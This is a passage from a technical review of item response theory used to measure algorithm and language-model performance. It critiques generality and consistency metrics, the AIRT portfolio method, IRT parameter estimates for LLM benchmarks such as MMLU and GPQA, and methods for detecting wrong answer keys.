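$$G_j=\frac{1}{\sum_h \big(\sigma_j^{[h]}\big)^2}$$

Algorithm A has no variance in any group, so its generality is infinite. Algorithm B has a variance of 0.25 in each of the ten groups, so its generality is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

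They also define regularity, the inverse of the variance of an algorithm's results over all problems, regardless of difficulty. For right and wrong answers this variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy, so regularity adds no information beyond accuracy. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo conclude that an extra parameter can't add information when results are binary. That is true of regularity, which is the same for A and B, but not of generality, which differs between them even though all their results are binary.

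More seriously, the formula also gives infinite generality to an algorithm C that solves the 50 hardest instances and fails the 50 easiest, because C's results have no variance within any group. Yet Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo introduce generality as a measure of whether an agent is good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones. An agent that scores exactly 0.5 on every problem has infinite generality too. The value also depends on the number of bins, and with a single bin it equals regularity.

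They applied the measure to two collections of video games. For Atari 2600 games, they gathered published scores for about 40 learning techniques on 49 games and counted a score at or above human level as a success. They removed eight games on which every technique had the same result. The other collection came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), in which 23 programs played five levels of each of 49 games five times, a total of 28,175 trials. They estimated the difficulties by fitting a 2PL model to the successes and failures, and calculated the variances from the scores.

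More able agents were not clearly less general. For this comparison, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used the steepness of each agent's curve at a score of one half as a stand-in for generality. Its correlation with ability was −0.16 for the Atari techniques and −0.03 for the GVGAI programs. They find it reassuring that progress on these benchmarks has not come mainly from a loss of generality, but the samples are too small to show that. With 23 GVGAI programs, a correlation of −0.03 has a 95% interval from about −0.44 to 0.39, and the Atari interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.16. Many of the Atari techniques are also variants of one method, deep Q-learning, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

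The analysis also left out the games with negative discrimination. One of them, *Tennis*, had the highest fitted difficulty of any Atari game, 8.22, and a discrimination of −0.13. Those values give a technique of average ability a 74% chance of success, so the game isn't hard in the ordinary sense. An agent can avoid a bad score by never serving, which may be why weaker techniques do well. If weak techniques succeed at a game and strong ones fail, that is good evidence that the strong ones are not general, and leaving the game out makes them look better. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recognise that negative discrimination can come from either a flaw in the game or a lack of generality in the agents.

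### Capability and spread

Three years later, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, replaced the definition. They start from an agent's average result ψ(*h*) at each difficulty *h*, which is the agent's version of the classifier characteristic curve. Capability Ψ is the area under this curve, and spread *S* measures how far the curve is from a single vertical drop:

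$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh,\qquad S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}$$

Generality is now 1/*S*. The formula is easiest to understand for a curve that starts at 1 and falls to 0. Suppose an agent works through a series of increasingly hard problems and starts to fail at some difficulty, which varies from one series to another. If ψ(*h*) is the chance that it has not yet started to fail at difficulty *h*, then Ψ is the average difficulty at which it starts to fail, and *S* is the standard deviation of that difficulty.

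The new definition handles algorithm C correctly. The table below uses a difficulty scale from 0 to 10 and includes a version of generality normalised to between −1 and 1.

| Algorithm | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality | 2018 generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: solves the easier half | 5 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| B: solves half at every level | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C: solves the harder half | 5 | 7.1 | −1 | Infinite |

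Hernández-Orallo and colleagues present capability and generality as independent of any population, provided that the difficulties come from the problems themselves. For example, they measured the difficulty of letter series by a form of algorithmic complexity. But there are often several reasonable measures of difficulty, and a classifier's capability and generality depend on which one is used. They compared 419 classifiers on the iris data, a set of 150 flowers from three species. The correlation between generality and capability was −0.32 when a flower's difficulty was the share of its ten nearest neighbours from other species, and 0.11 when it was the depth at which a decision tree classifies the flower. Between the first measure and the second, the most capable classifier changed from a neural network to a linear discriminant, and the most general one from a hybrid of decision tree and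 naive Bayes to a support vector machine.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had no way to measure a video game's difficulty from the game itself, so they went back to using other agents' results. In one analysis of the Atari games, they defined difficulty as the share of agents that scored below a human reference. The average normalised generality was 0.88, much higher than the 0.31 for people solving mazes, where difficulty was based on the maze itself.

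The method itself produces much of the 0.88. If difficulty is the share of the pool that fails, the pool's average success rate must fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 as difficulty rises. A straight line has a normalised generality of about 0.8. Equally able agents that succeeded at random, with only the pass rate differing between games, would therefore look very general.

### Algorithms as items

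Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles get a second number for each algorithm by inverting the standard mapping. Their method, algorithmic item response theory (AIRT), treats datasets or other problem instances as respondents and algorithms as items. Fitting the model gives each algorithm a difficulty and a discrimination, and each dataset a single number, θ. Algorithms score high on datasets with high θ, so θ now measures how easy a dataset is.

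The inverted mapping usually provides more data for estimating each item's parameters. They are estimated from one column of results, which has one entry per instance rather than one per algorithm, and instances usually outnumber algorithms. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles tested AIRT on ten scenarios from the ASlib repository, each with 8 to 38 algorithms. Six of the ten have more than 500 instances, the number of examinees that Hambleton and Jones recommend.

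The inverted model describes each dataset only by its easiness and no longer gives it a discrimination parameter. A negative discrimination value therefore can't flag a dataset on which strong algorithms do badly and weak ones do well. This makes the inversion better suited to choosing algorithms than to finding faulty instances.

### The continuous response model

For scores, AIRT uses the continuous response model, which Samejima (1973) developed in *Homogeneous case of the continuous response model*. Take a score *y* between 0 and a maximum *k*, and convert it to log-odds:

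$$z=\ln\frac{y}{k-y}$$

A score of half the maximum becomes *z* = 0. The chance that a respondent with trait θ scores at least *y* on an item is then

$$P(Y\ge y\mid\theta)=\Phi\big(\alpha(\theta-\beta-\gamma z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the discrimination, β is the difficulty and γ is a scaling factor.

The roles of α and γ are clearer after a small rearrangement. If αγ is positive, dividing by it inside the brackets gives

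$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\frac{\theta-\beta}{\gamma}-z}{1/(\alpha\gamma)}\right)$$

This is the chance that a normal variable exceeds *z* when its mean is (θ − β)/γ and its standard deviation is 1/(αγ). So for a given θ,

$$z\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\theta-\beta}{\gamma},\ \frac{1}{(\alpha\gamma)^2}\right)$$

The model is a straight line with normal noise on the log-odds scale. Its slope is 1/γ, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/|αγ|, and |α| is the size of the slope divided by the noise. (It is also the same formula as Song and Flach's logistic model for scores, with different letters.)

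The usual fitting procedure, which Shojima published in 2005, requires α and γ to be positive because its likelihood contains their logarithms. If an item's scores fall as θ rises, the estimate of γ becomes negative and the procedure stops.

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles noticed that the model only requires the product αγ to be positive, so they let both parameters be negative together and used the logarithms of their absolute values. At each step, γ takes the sign of the covariance between the algorithm's log-odds scores and the current estimates of easiness, and α takes the same sign. Kandanaarachchi's manual for the accompanying R package, *Evaluation of Algorithm Collections Using Item Response Theory*, describes this as an update to an existing package's estimation code.

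The four basic measures in AIRT come directly from the fitted parameters.

| Measure | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset difficulty | −θ | How hard the dataset is for this pool of algorithms |
| Anomalousness | True if α < 0 | The algorithm does better on hard datasets than on easy ones |
| Consistency | 1/\|α\| | The algorithm gives similar scores whatever the difficulty |
| Difficulty limit | −β | The hardest datasets the algorithm can handle |

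### Whose difficulty the scale measures

The easiness of dataset *i* is a weighted average over the algorithms:

$$\theta_i=\frac{\sum_j \alpha_j^2(\beta_j+\gamma_j z_{ij})}{\sum_j \alpha_j^2}$$

Each algorithm's score gives an estimate of the dataset's easiness, β + γ*z*, and the weight α² depends on how closely the algorithm's scores follow the common scale.

The main case study of Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, OpenML-Weka, contains the accuracies of 30 classifiers from the Weka software library on 105 datasets. Three classifiers, JRip, J48 and FURIA, together have 46% of the total weight, as calculated from the published consistency values. JRip and FURIA learn rules by closely related methods, and J48 is a decision tree. A random forest has 4%, and OLM, an ordinal learning method, has less than 0.1%.

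"Difficulty" in this study therefore largely means difficulty for single trees and sets of rules. A pool with several related methods will tend to skew the results toward those methods, just as near-duplicate instances can skew results in the standard mapping. Replacing some of the trees with neural networks could change how the datasets rank by difficulty.

None of the 30 classifiers was anomalous. Because a straight line has only one direction, the anomaly flag can only detect an algorithm whose scores rise with difficulty overall. In PROTEUS, a set of constraint problems, four solvers got worse up to a difficulty of about −0.2, then improved for a stretch before declining again. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles call this behavior locally anomalous and detect it with a separate curve for each algorithm.

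An algorithm's difficulty limit, −β, is the difficulty at which its expected log-odds score is zero. The algorithm typically gets half of the maximum score there, so the limit is not a strict cutoff. In OpenML-Weka, half of the maximum is an accuracy of 0.5, no better than random guessing on a balanced two-class dataset. The random forest had the highest limit, 2.06, and naive Bayes had the third highest, 1.97, although 22 of the 30 classifiers had a higher average accuracy than naive Bayes.

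The likely reason is that naive Bayes has noisy scores. If an algorithm usually does well but sometimes does very badly, its typical score can be high while its average is mediocre. The fitted model predicted an average accuracy of 0.88 for naive Bayes, the highest of any classifier, but its actual average was 0.75. An anomalous algorithm would do better above −β than below it, so the limit would work in reverse.

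### What consistency measures

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles argue that an algorithm with a small |α| doesn't discriminate between datasets, so it gives similar scores on easy and hard ones. They add that this is not always a virtue, because an algorithm can be consistently bad. But |α| is the slope divided by the noise. It can be small because the slope is small or because the noise is large, so a consistent algorithm and an extremely erratic one can have the same |α|. For example, two algorithms with β = 0 and α = 0.5 both have a consistency of 2. If the first has γ = 5, its log-odds score rises by only 0.2 per unit of easiness, with a standard deviation of 0.4. On datasets with θ = 0, about two thirds of its scores are between 0.40 and 0.60 of the maximum. If the second has γ = 0.5, its log-odds score rises by 2 per unit, with a standard deviation of 4, and about two thirds of its scores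 on the same datasets are between 0.02 and 0.98.

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles reported all three parameters for three constraint solvers in the CSP-Minizinc-2016 scenario, where scores are based on the reciprocal of run time. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas above.

| Solver | α | γ | Consistency | Change in log-odds score per unit of easiness | Standard deviation at fixed easiness |
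|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaifaCSP | 1.73 | 2.72 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| MZN/Gurobi | 1.14 | 2.49 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| iZplus | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

By the AIRT measure, iZplus is the most consistent of the three algorithms. Yet it is the least consistent in both ordinary senses of the word, because its scores change the most with difficulty and vary the most among problems of equal difficulty.

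The later description by Oldfield and colleagues departs further from the formula. The standard deviation at a fixed difficulty is the consistency divided by |γ|, so for a given γ, the scores fluctuate more when consistency is high. Oldfield and colleagues instead write that an algorithm with low consistency has fluctuating scores on datasets of similar difficulty.

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles tested how well the model fits each of the 30 classifiers in OpenML-Weka. They calculated the mean squared error between each classifier's actual accuracies and the model's most probable values. They also calculated the area under the cumulative distribution of the absolute errors, where a larger area means a better fit. Finally, they compared each classifier's actual and predicted "effectiveness", which is the area under a curve showing how often the classifier comes within a given distance of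 the top score. On a scale from 0 to 1, this area is roughly the average score.

The most consistent classifiers are the hardest to predict. The nine with the highest consistency are also the nine with the largest squared errors, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.95. High consistency therefore does not mean steady scores, which should be easy to predict. In this study, high consistency mostly indicates that the common scale fails to explain a classifier's accuracy.

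OLM has by far the highest consistency, 3.77, and the lowest difficulty limit, −1.18, from which Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles conclude that it is consistently poor. Its average accuracy is indeed low, at about 0.41 compared with 0.85 for the random forest. But the model's predictions of OLM's accuracy have a mean squared error of 0.164, so they typically differ from its actual accuracy by 0.40, compared with 0.08 for the random forest. The predictions for OLM are too low by 0.24 on average, and correcting for this still leaves a typical gap of about 0.33, which is too large for a classifier that performs about equally badly everywhere.

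A better interpretation of 1/|α| is the standard error of an estimate of how easy a dataset is, based on a single algorithm's score. For J48 it is 0.27, on a scale where the datasets have a standard deviation of about 1, so J48 is a good gauge of difficulty. For OLM it is 3.77, which makes OLM useless for this purpose.

An agent is general in the 2018 sense if its results vary little among problems of equal difficulty. In AIRT, this means a small 1/|αγ|, which for a given slope corresponds to low consistency. Reporting the slope 1/γ and the standard deviation 1/|αγ| separately would avoid confusing generality with consistency, and it requires no new estimation.

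### Strengths and weaknesses along the scale

AIRT also describes each algorithm more flexibly. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles fit a smoothing spline to each algorithm's scores as a function of dataset difficulty. This curve balances closeness to the points against smoothness, and it can bend to show local improvements that the anomaly flag misses. At each level of difficulty, an algorithm is strong if its curve is within a chosen margin ε of the highest curve, and weak if it is within ε of the lowest. An algorithm's latent trait occupancy is the share of datasets at difficulty levels where it is strong.

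With ε = 0, only six of the 30 classifiers have any strengths in OpenML-Weka. The random forest leads on 41% of the datasets, a logistic model tree (LMT) on 28% and boosted J48 trees on 27%. When ε is 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, 14 classifiers have strengths, and LMT overtakes the random forest, being strong on 90% of the datasets compared with 79%. LMT is often a close second, which a count of wins does not show. OLM is weak over most of the scale at both values of ε.

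These results are more informative than the consistency scores, and they depend less on the model, which is needed only to order the datasets. But some of the results are based on very few datasets. The random forest is the only strong classifier at difficulties between 1.5 and 2. If difficulties are roughly normal, as Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles expect, about five of the 105 datasets lie in that range. A multilayer perceptron has an occupancy of 0.01 at ε = 0, which corresponds to a single dataset. The choice of ε also affects which classifiers count as strong, and a margin of 0.01 is small compared with the typical error of 0.08 in the model's predictions for the random forest. Bootstrap intervals for the curves would help readers judge which strengths are real.

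All the classifiers ran with fixed settings. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles name this as a limitation because changing a classifier's settings would in effect create a different algorithm with its own curve, so a method that looks weak on hard datasets may only need tuning.

### Choosing a portfolio

The curves also suggest which algorithms to keep if one can keep only a few. The AIRT portfolio consists of the algorithms that are strong somewhere on the scale. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles compared it with two alternatives. One takes the algorithms with the highest Shapley values, a measure from game theory of each member's average contribution to a group. The other, called topset, takes the algorithms that are most often the best.

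Their criterion is the performance gap, which is the difference on each instance between the best score of any algorithm and the best score within the portfolio. They averaged this gap over instances, using ten-fold cross-validation. For portfolios of five algorithms, AIRT had the smallest gap in eight of the ten scenarios.

AIRT's advantage varies widely. Its gap was about a quarter of the better alternative's on a set of graph problems and less than half on PROTEUS. In four scenarios it was 8% to 22% smaller. The difference was 3% in CSP-Minizinc-2016, and OpenML-Weka was practically a tie, with gaps of 0.0553 and 0.0556. Topset was marginally better on ASP-POTASSCO, and the Shapley portfolio was better on SAT11-INDU, where most of the algorithms have similar curves. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles conclude that AIRT works best when the algorithms are diverse. This makes sense, because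 covering different parts of the scale gains little if the same algorithms do well everywhere.

Both alternatives rank algorithms individually and take the top five, so they can pick several that succeed on the same instances. A stronger baseline would build the portfolio one algorithm at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the gap on the training data. This method needs no item response model and optimises the criterion directly. Without that comparison, the results show that AIRT is a good way to avoid redundant choices, but not that avoiding them requires estimating difficulty.

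The performance gap also assumes that the user will pick the best member of the portfolio for every instance. To do so, the user must either run all five algorithms or predict which will do best. AIRT's curves can guide the prediction only if the user knows the new instance's difficulty, which AIRT estimates from algorithms' results on it. Running J48 alone might be enough to estimate a new classification dataset's difficulty roughly, but even one run of a slow solver on a hard optimisation problem may take a long time.

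### Instance space analysis

Instance space analysis, which Smith-Miles and colleagues have developed since 2012, avoids this difficulty by describing instances with features. It extends a framework for algorithm selection that Rice published in 1976. An analyst first computes features of each instance, such as the number of classes in a dataset or the density of a graph. The analyst then projects the instances onto a plane, using a projection that makes the relation between features and performance easy to see. Each algorithm does well in certain regions of the plane. The analyst can also calculate a boundary on the plane and look for areas inside it that contain no test instances.

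A new instance can go on the map once its features are computed, before any algorithm has run on it. The map may also help explain a failure, for instance by showing that an algorithm does badly wherever the classes overlap. But the method depends on good features, and Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles describe finding them as a significant challenge, which AIRT avoids.

AIRT loses information by putting all instances on a single line. Suppose that half the datasets at some level of difficulty have straight class boundaries and half have curved ones. Logistic regression has an accuracy of 0.9 on the straight ones and 0.6 on the curved ones, a nearest-neighbour rule has the reverse, and a decision tree has 0.8 on all of them. The curves for logistic regression and nearest neighbour both pass through 0.75 at this difficulty, so with ε = 0.01 only the tree is strong and enters the portfolio. Its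 gap is 0.1 on every dataset, while the other two together would have a gap of zero. An instance space with a feature for the shape of the boundary would separate the two kinds of dataset and show where each of those two algorithms is more accurate.

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles point out that algorithms with poor average results often have a niche in an instance space where they beat the others. Because AIRT assumes a one-dimensional trait, it can find such a niche only if the niche's instances are concentrated at one level of difficulty. Oldfield and colleagues leave a multidimensional trait to future work. In the example above, a second dimension could separate the two kinds of dataset without any features, because the response matrix already shows logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour rule performing differently on them.

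## Item parameters of language-model benchmarks, checked against the answer keys

Most studies of language models keep the standard mapping, in which models are respondents and single benchmark questions are items. Each question has an answer key, and a wrong key causes the same problems as a wrong label on a data point.

### From human answers to pools of models

An early study, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016), used people as the respondents. For each of 180 sentence pairs from a benchmark, nearly 1,000 crowd workers judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers removed pairs that fitted the item response model badly or hardly separated the workers, which left 124. They then scored a neural network on the same scale as the workers. It got 96.5% of the easier "follows from" pairs right,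 which put it only at the 45th percentile because the workers also found those pairs easy. On the harder contradictions, its accuracy of 78.9% put it at the 96th percentile.

Later studies used models instead of people as respondents. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues built a leaderboard from estimates of hidden skill and difficulty, and used it to find annotation errors, among other things. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), Vania, Htut and colleagues fitted one three-parameter model to 29 datasets. Their 90 respondents were 18 language models, each saved at five stages of its training. For 4% of the questions, all 90 respondents were right or all 90 were wrong, so the data did not constrain discrimination for those questions.

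Vania and colleagues estimated how useful a question would be for comparing future models by taking the slope of its curve at the ability of the best model in the pool. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, was among the three best datasets by this measure. When they refitted without their four strongest models, the datasets' scores correlated at 0.95 with the originals, but HellaSwag was one of five datasets whose score changed noticeably. Four years later, another team applied the same measure to newer models, and HellaSwag came eighth out of 11. The best models had by then reached the flat upper part of the curves for the same questions.

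### Twelve models and 41,871 questions

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a four-parameter model to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, with only 12 language models as respondents, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. Eight were strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3. The team added four small models because a pool of only strong models would solve most of the questions.

Their estimator, PSN-IRT, consists of two small neural networks. One takes a code unique to each model and outputs the model's ability. The other takes a code unique to each question and outputs the question's *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The inputs contain no text. The four-parameter formula turns the outputs into a probability of success, and training adjusts both networks so that these probabilities match the observed answers as closely as possible.

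PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of held-out answers correctly, against 70% to 73% for conventional fits. Little of this gain comes from the extra item parameters. With difficulty as the only item parameter, the same networks reached 79.5%, and adding discrimination lowered accuracy to 75.6%. If overfitting or an unlucky training run can lower accuracy by four points, a gain of half a point is weak evidence for adding three more parameters per question. Zhou and colleagues also report that PSN-IRT ranked the models identically on two halves of the test data, while most conventional fits had a rank correlation of 0.97. With 12 models there are 66 pairs, so 0.97 means that one pair changed order.

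The table gives the average parameters for six of the benchmarks. The last column is the slope measure that Vania and colleagues introduced.

| Benchmark | Difficulty, *b* | Discrimination, *a* | Ceiling, *d* | Slope at the best model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.0145 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.0142 |
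| MATH (mathematics problems) | −0.24 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.0054 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | −0.79 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.0038 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | −0.84 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.0067 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | −1.04 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.0047 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from such figures that no benchmark does well on every measure. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, for example, are among the three hardest of the 11 but discriminate least. They also infer from the small slopes that the best models are close to the ceiling on many questions. Even the hardest questions rarely have a difficulty above 1, while the best models have abilities well above 3. Zhou and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the benchmarks cannot challenge those models.

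The last of these conclusions doesn't follow, because a low ceiling can reduce the chance of success just as a high difficulty can. With the average TheoremQA parameters, a model with θ = 3 has a 47% chance of success, so the benchmark is hardly easy. If the ceiling *d* were fixed at 1, the same chance would require a difficulty of about 3.3. Saturation is a safer conclusion for GSM8K and HellaSwag, whose average ceilings are above 0.9, though counting right answers would have shown it too.

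### What twelve respondents can support

A column of twelve right-or-wrong answers can take only 4,096 forms, and there are ten times as many questions. Many questions must therefore have identical columns and cannot be distinguished from the data. If PSN-IRT gives two such questions different parameters, the difference comes from the training procedure.

The guessing parameter depends mostly on the four weak models. If each picks one of four options at random, there is a 5% chance that at least three of them will be right on a given question. This would happen on about 710 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, and many of those could reasonably be given a fitted floor of 0.75 or more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusually high floors indicate contamination, meaning that the questions or answers were in the models' training data, and give the example of a psychology question with *c* = 0.75. They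 may be right, but random guessing could also explain such a value.

The ceiling depends on the eight strong models. If four of them solve a question, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.16 to 0.84, so the question could be very hard or fairly easy for models of this strength.

Discrimination in this pool mainly measures the gap between the eight strong models and the four weak ones. When Zhou and colleagues picked the 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination, the strong models' scores on them had almost no variance. Anyone comparing strong models would want a different set of questions.

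Zhou and colleagues tested how stable the parameters were by refitting on random subsets of the questions. With 70% of the questions, the discriminations correlated at only 0.74 with those from the full fit. They should have barely changed, because dropping some questions leaves the answers to the others unchanged, and the abilities of 12 models hardly move when thousands of questions remain. Dropping models instead would have been a more relevant test, and would probably have given lower figures.

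The benchmark averages are more trustworthy than the values for single questions because much of the random error cancels over hundreds of questions, but they still reflect the quirks of these 12 models.

### Probabilities of the right answer

More respondents would help, and so would more information per answer. A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability, and researchers can record the probability of the correct option instead of whether the answer was right or wrong, as in *β³-IRT*.

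Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine the two kinds of record in a single 2PL fit, because some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. For model *i* and question *j*, let *q* be either the probability given to the correct option or a plain 1 or 0, and let μ be the 2PL's expected response. Their method minimises

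$$L=-\sum_{i,j}\big[q_{ij}\ln\mu_{ij}+(1-q_{ij})\ln(1-\mu_{ij})\big]$$

For ones and zeros, this is the negative log-likelihood. For probabilities, it is not the likelihood of any particular distribution, so the method needs no counterpart to the beta distribution in *β³-IRT*, but the method does assume that both kinds of record have the same expected value, μ.

Under that assumption, a probability is at least as precise as a right-or-wrong answer. Since *q* lies between 0 and 1, *q*² is never larger than *q*, so the variance of *q* cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), the variance of a right-or-wrong answer with the same mean μ. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 questions and 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the errors in *a* and *b* slightly more than adding 100 more models with right-or-wrong answers.

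Mixing the two kinds of data can also make the estimates worse. Adding some models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities at first increased the errors in the item parameters. The fit gives every record the same weight, so the noisy records reduce the benefit of the precise ones.

The size of the gain depends on how noisy the simulated probabilities are. At μ = 0.5, Takayama and Shimizu gave them a standard deviation of 0.11, against 0.5 for a right-or-wrong answer. They based this on studies of how much a model's probabilities vary across repeats of the same query. But two models of equal ability can consistently give the correct option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 because their knowledge differs. Repeating a query doesn't reveal this variation, which is probably much larger, so the gain on real benchmarks should be smaller.

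### Which MMLU subjects discriminate

Takayama and Shimizu then fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, using 6,544 models. All but 57 had probabilities from the archived Open LLM Leaderboard, and 79 had right-or-wrong answers from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. The table shows the three subjects with the highest average discrimination and the three with the lowest. (Their formula includes the constant *D* = 1.702, so their discriminations must be multiplied by 1.702 for comparison with the others here.)

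| Subject | Questions | Average *a* | Questions with *a* = 0 | Median *b* where *a* > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 1.93 | 5 | −0.94 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 1.88 | 97 | −0.93 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 1.87 | 62 | −0.90 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.24 | 58 | 1.19 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.17 | 46 | 2.11 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 0.16 | 121 | 2.33 |

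Mathematics questions can separate language models well. In the fit by Zhou and colleagues, MATH and GSM8K had the highest average discrimination of all 11 benchmarks. Models answering those two can write out their working, while both MMLU leaderboards recorded an immediate choice of option. A model that could solve a problem in ten lines may do little better than chance when it has to name the letter at once. The pools differ as well, but the contrast with the MMLU results suggests that discrimination depends as much on how a question is asked as on the question itself.

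Across all subjects, 3,697 of the 14,042 questions got a discrimination of exactly zero. Some of these may have wrong answer keys, but the fit does not allow negative values, so it cannot show which ones.

Difficulty is poorly determined when discrimination is close to zero. The fit estimates the exponent of the curve as a straight line, *k*θ + *v*, and difficulty is the ability at which that line crosses zero, *b* = −*v*/*k*. If *v* = −0.5, the difficulty is 5 when *k* = 0.1 and 25 when *k* = 0.02. Yet a model of average ability has a 38% chance of success in both cases, and a model one unit better has a 40% chance in the first and 38% in the second. Even data from thousands of models would hardly distinguish the two curves. In the MMLU fits, a few such questions accounted for most of the total error in difficulty, so Takayama and Shimizu report medians.

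Twenty-two models had both kinds of record, and their right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates than their probabilities did. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. A model that assigns probability 0.4 to the correct option and 0.2 to each of the other three scores 0.4 on the probability measure and 1 on the right-or-wrong measure. The two records therefore don't have the same expected value, although the method assumes they do. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of ability was 0.13 from probabilities alone, 0.50 from right-or-wrong answers alone and 0.18 from both. For models with published probabilities, adding the right-or-wrong answers made the estimates less precise and shifted them upwards.

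### Two curves for every question

Unlike Takayama and Shimizu, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel check the answer keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, they use 114 models and seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions in all. Three benchmarks are factual (GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K). In the other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), the task is to pick the best of two or more responses to a prompt. Developers use these four to test reward models, which score responses during other models' training. Six of the 114 models are reward models.

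Land and Bikel left out near-duplicate models, whose results correlated at 0.8 or more. They also removed 137 questions on which the most common answer was tied or invalid and 1,685 on which all models except reward models agreed, leaving 19,164. They then estimated abilities from the 16,300 questions on which success correlated positively with accuracy on the rest of the same subset. Questions with wrong keys mostly fail this condition, so they had little influence on which models counted as strong.

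With the abilities fixed, the four-parameter model was fitted to each question separately. The questions can't all be ranked by their ceiling *d*, because nearly two thirds of the ceilings were above 0.999. The fit can also stop at a poor solution. One question with a wrong key got a ceiling of 0.73, which is not low enough to stand out.

So they fitted every question twice more, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, leaving *a*, *b* and *c* free. With *d* = 1 the curve rises towards certainty as ability increases. With *d* = 0 the formula becomes

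$$P(\theta)=c\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}\right)$$

which falls from *c* to zero, so the strongest models never give the keyed answer. The question's score is the log-likelihood of the falling curve minus that of the rising one, averaged over the models. A score of 0.05 over 114 models means that the falling curve makes the observed answers about 300 times as probable. The score was positive for 874 questions, or 5%.

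### Hard questions and unreachable keys

A hard question and a question with a wrong key can have similar failure rates, but their curves differ at the top of the ability scale. Suppose both have four options, the hard question has *a* = 2, *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 1, and the miskeyed question has *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.

| Ability | Hard question | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|
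| −1 | 26% | 22% |
| 0 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4% |

Responses from a pool that stops at θ = −1 could not distinguish these questions. In general, if a question is too hard for every model in the pool and they all guess, both curves can stay flat at 25% over the observed range, giving a score near zero.

A harder case is a question with a correct key and an attractive wrong option. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger ones know enough to be drawn to the wrong option, so accuracy falls as ability rises, just as it would with a wrong key. Land and Bikel think this happened on GPQA Diamond, whose writers designed the wrong options to attract non-experts. Six of its 165 questions had positive scores, including one about molecular symmetry. Land and Bikel treated all of GPQA's keys as correct because experts had checked them, and conclude that a high score is a reason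 to review a question but not enough to change its key.

Zhou and colleagues attributed GPQA's low average ceiling of 0.64 to flawed or vague questions. But with a larger and more recent pool of models, 96% of the questions fit a rising curve at least as well as a falling one, so most of them were probably just hard for the 12 earlier models.

The test also misses a wrong key if the strongest models make the same mistake as whoever wrote it, since success then rises with ability as usual. It gives no information about questions on which all the models agree. Land and Bikel inspected by hand the 27 questions that every model except the reward models got "wrong". They judged 22 of the keys to be wrong and the other five to be matters of taste.

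### How much the model adds to counting

To measure how well the scores find wrong keys, Land and Bikel asked GPT-5.4 to class each key as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. They gave it up to three arguments from strong models for the keyed answer and up to three for the main alternative. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the 200 highest-scoring questions had wrong keys. The table compares this ranking with other ways of ranking the same questions. Average precision summarises the whole ranking and would be 1 if every wrong key came before every correct one.

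| Ranking by | Wrong keys in top 100 | In top 200 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve | 98% | 95% | 0.84 |
| Failures among the ten most able models | 89% | 91.5% | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and the verdicts | 93% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Low correlation with accuracy on other questions | 98% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Low ceiling, *d* | 95% | 87% | 0.70 |
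| Low discrimination in an ordinary 2PL | 95% | 72.5% | 0.64 |
| Failures among all models | 80% | 73.5% | 0.53 |

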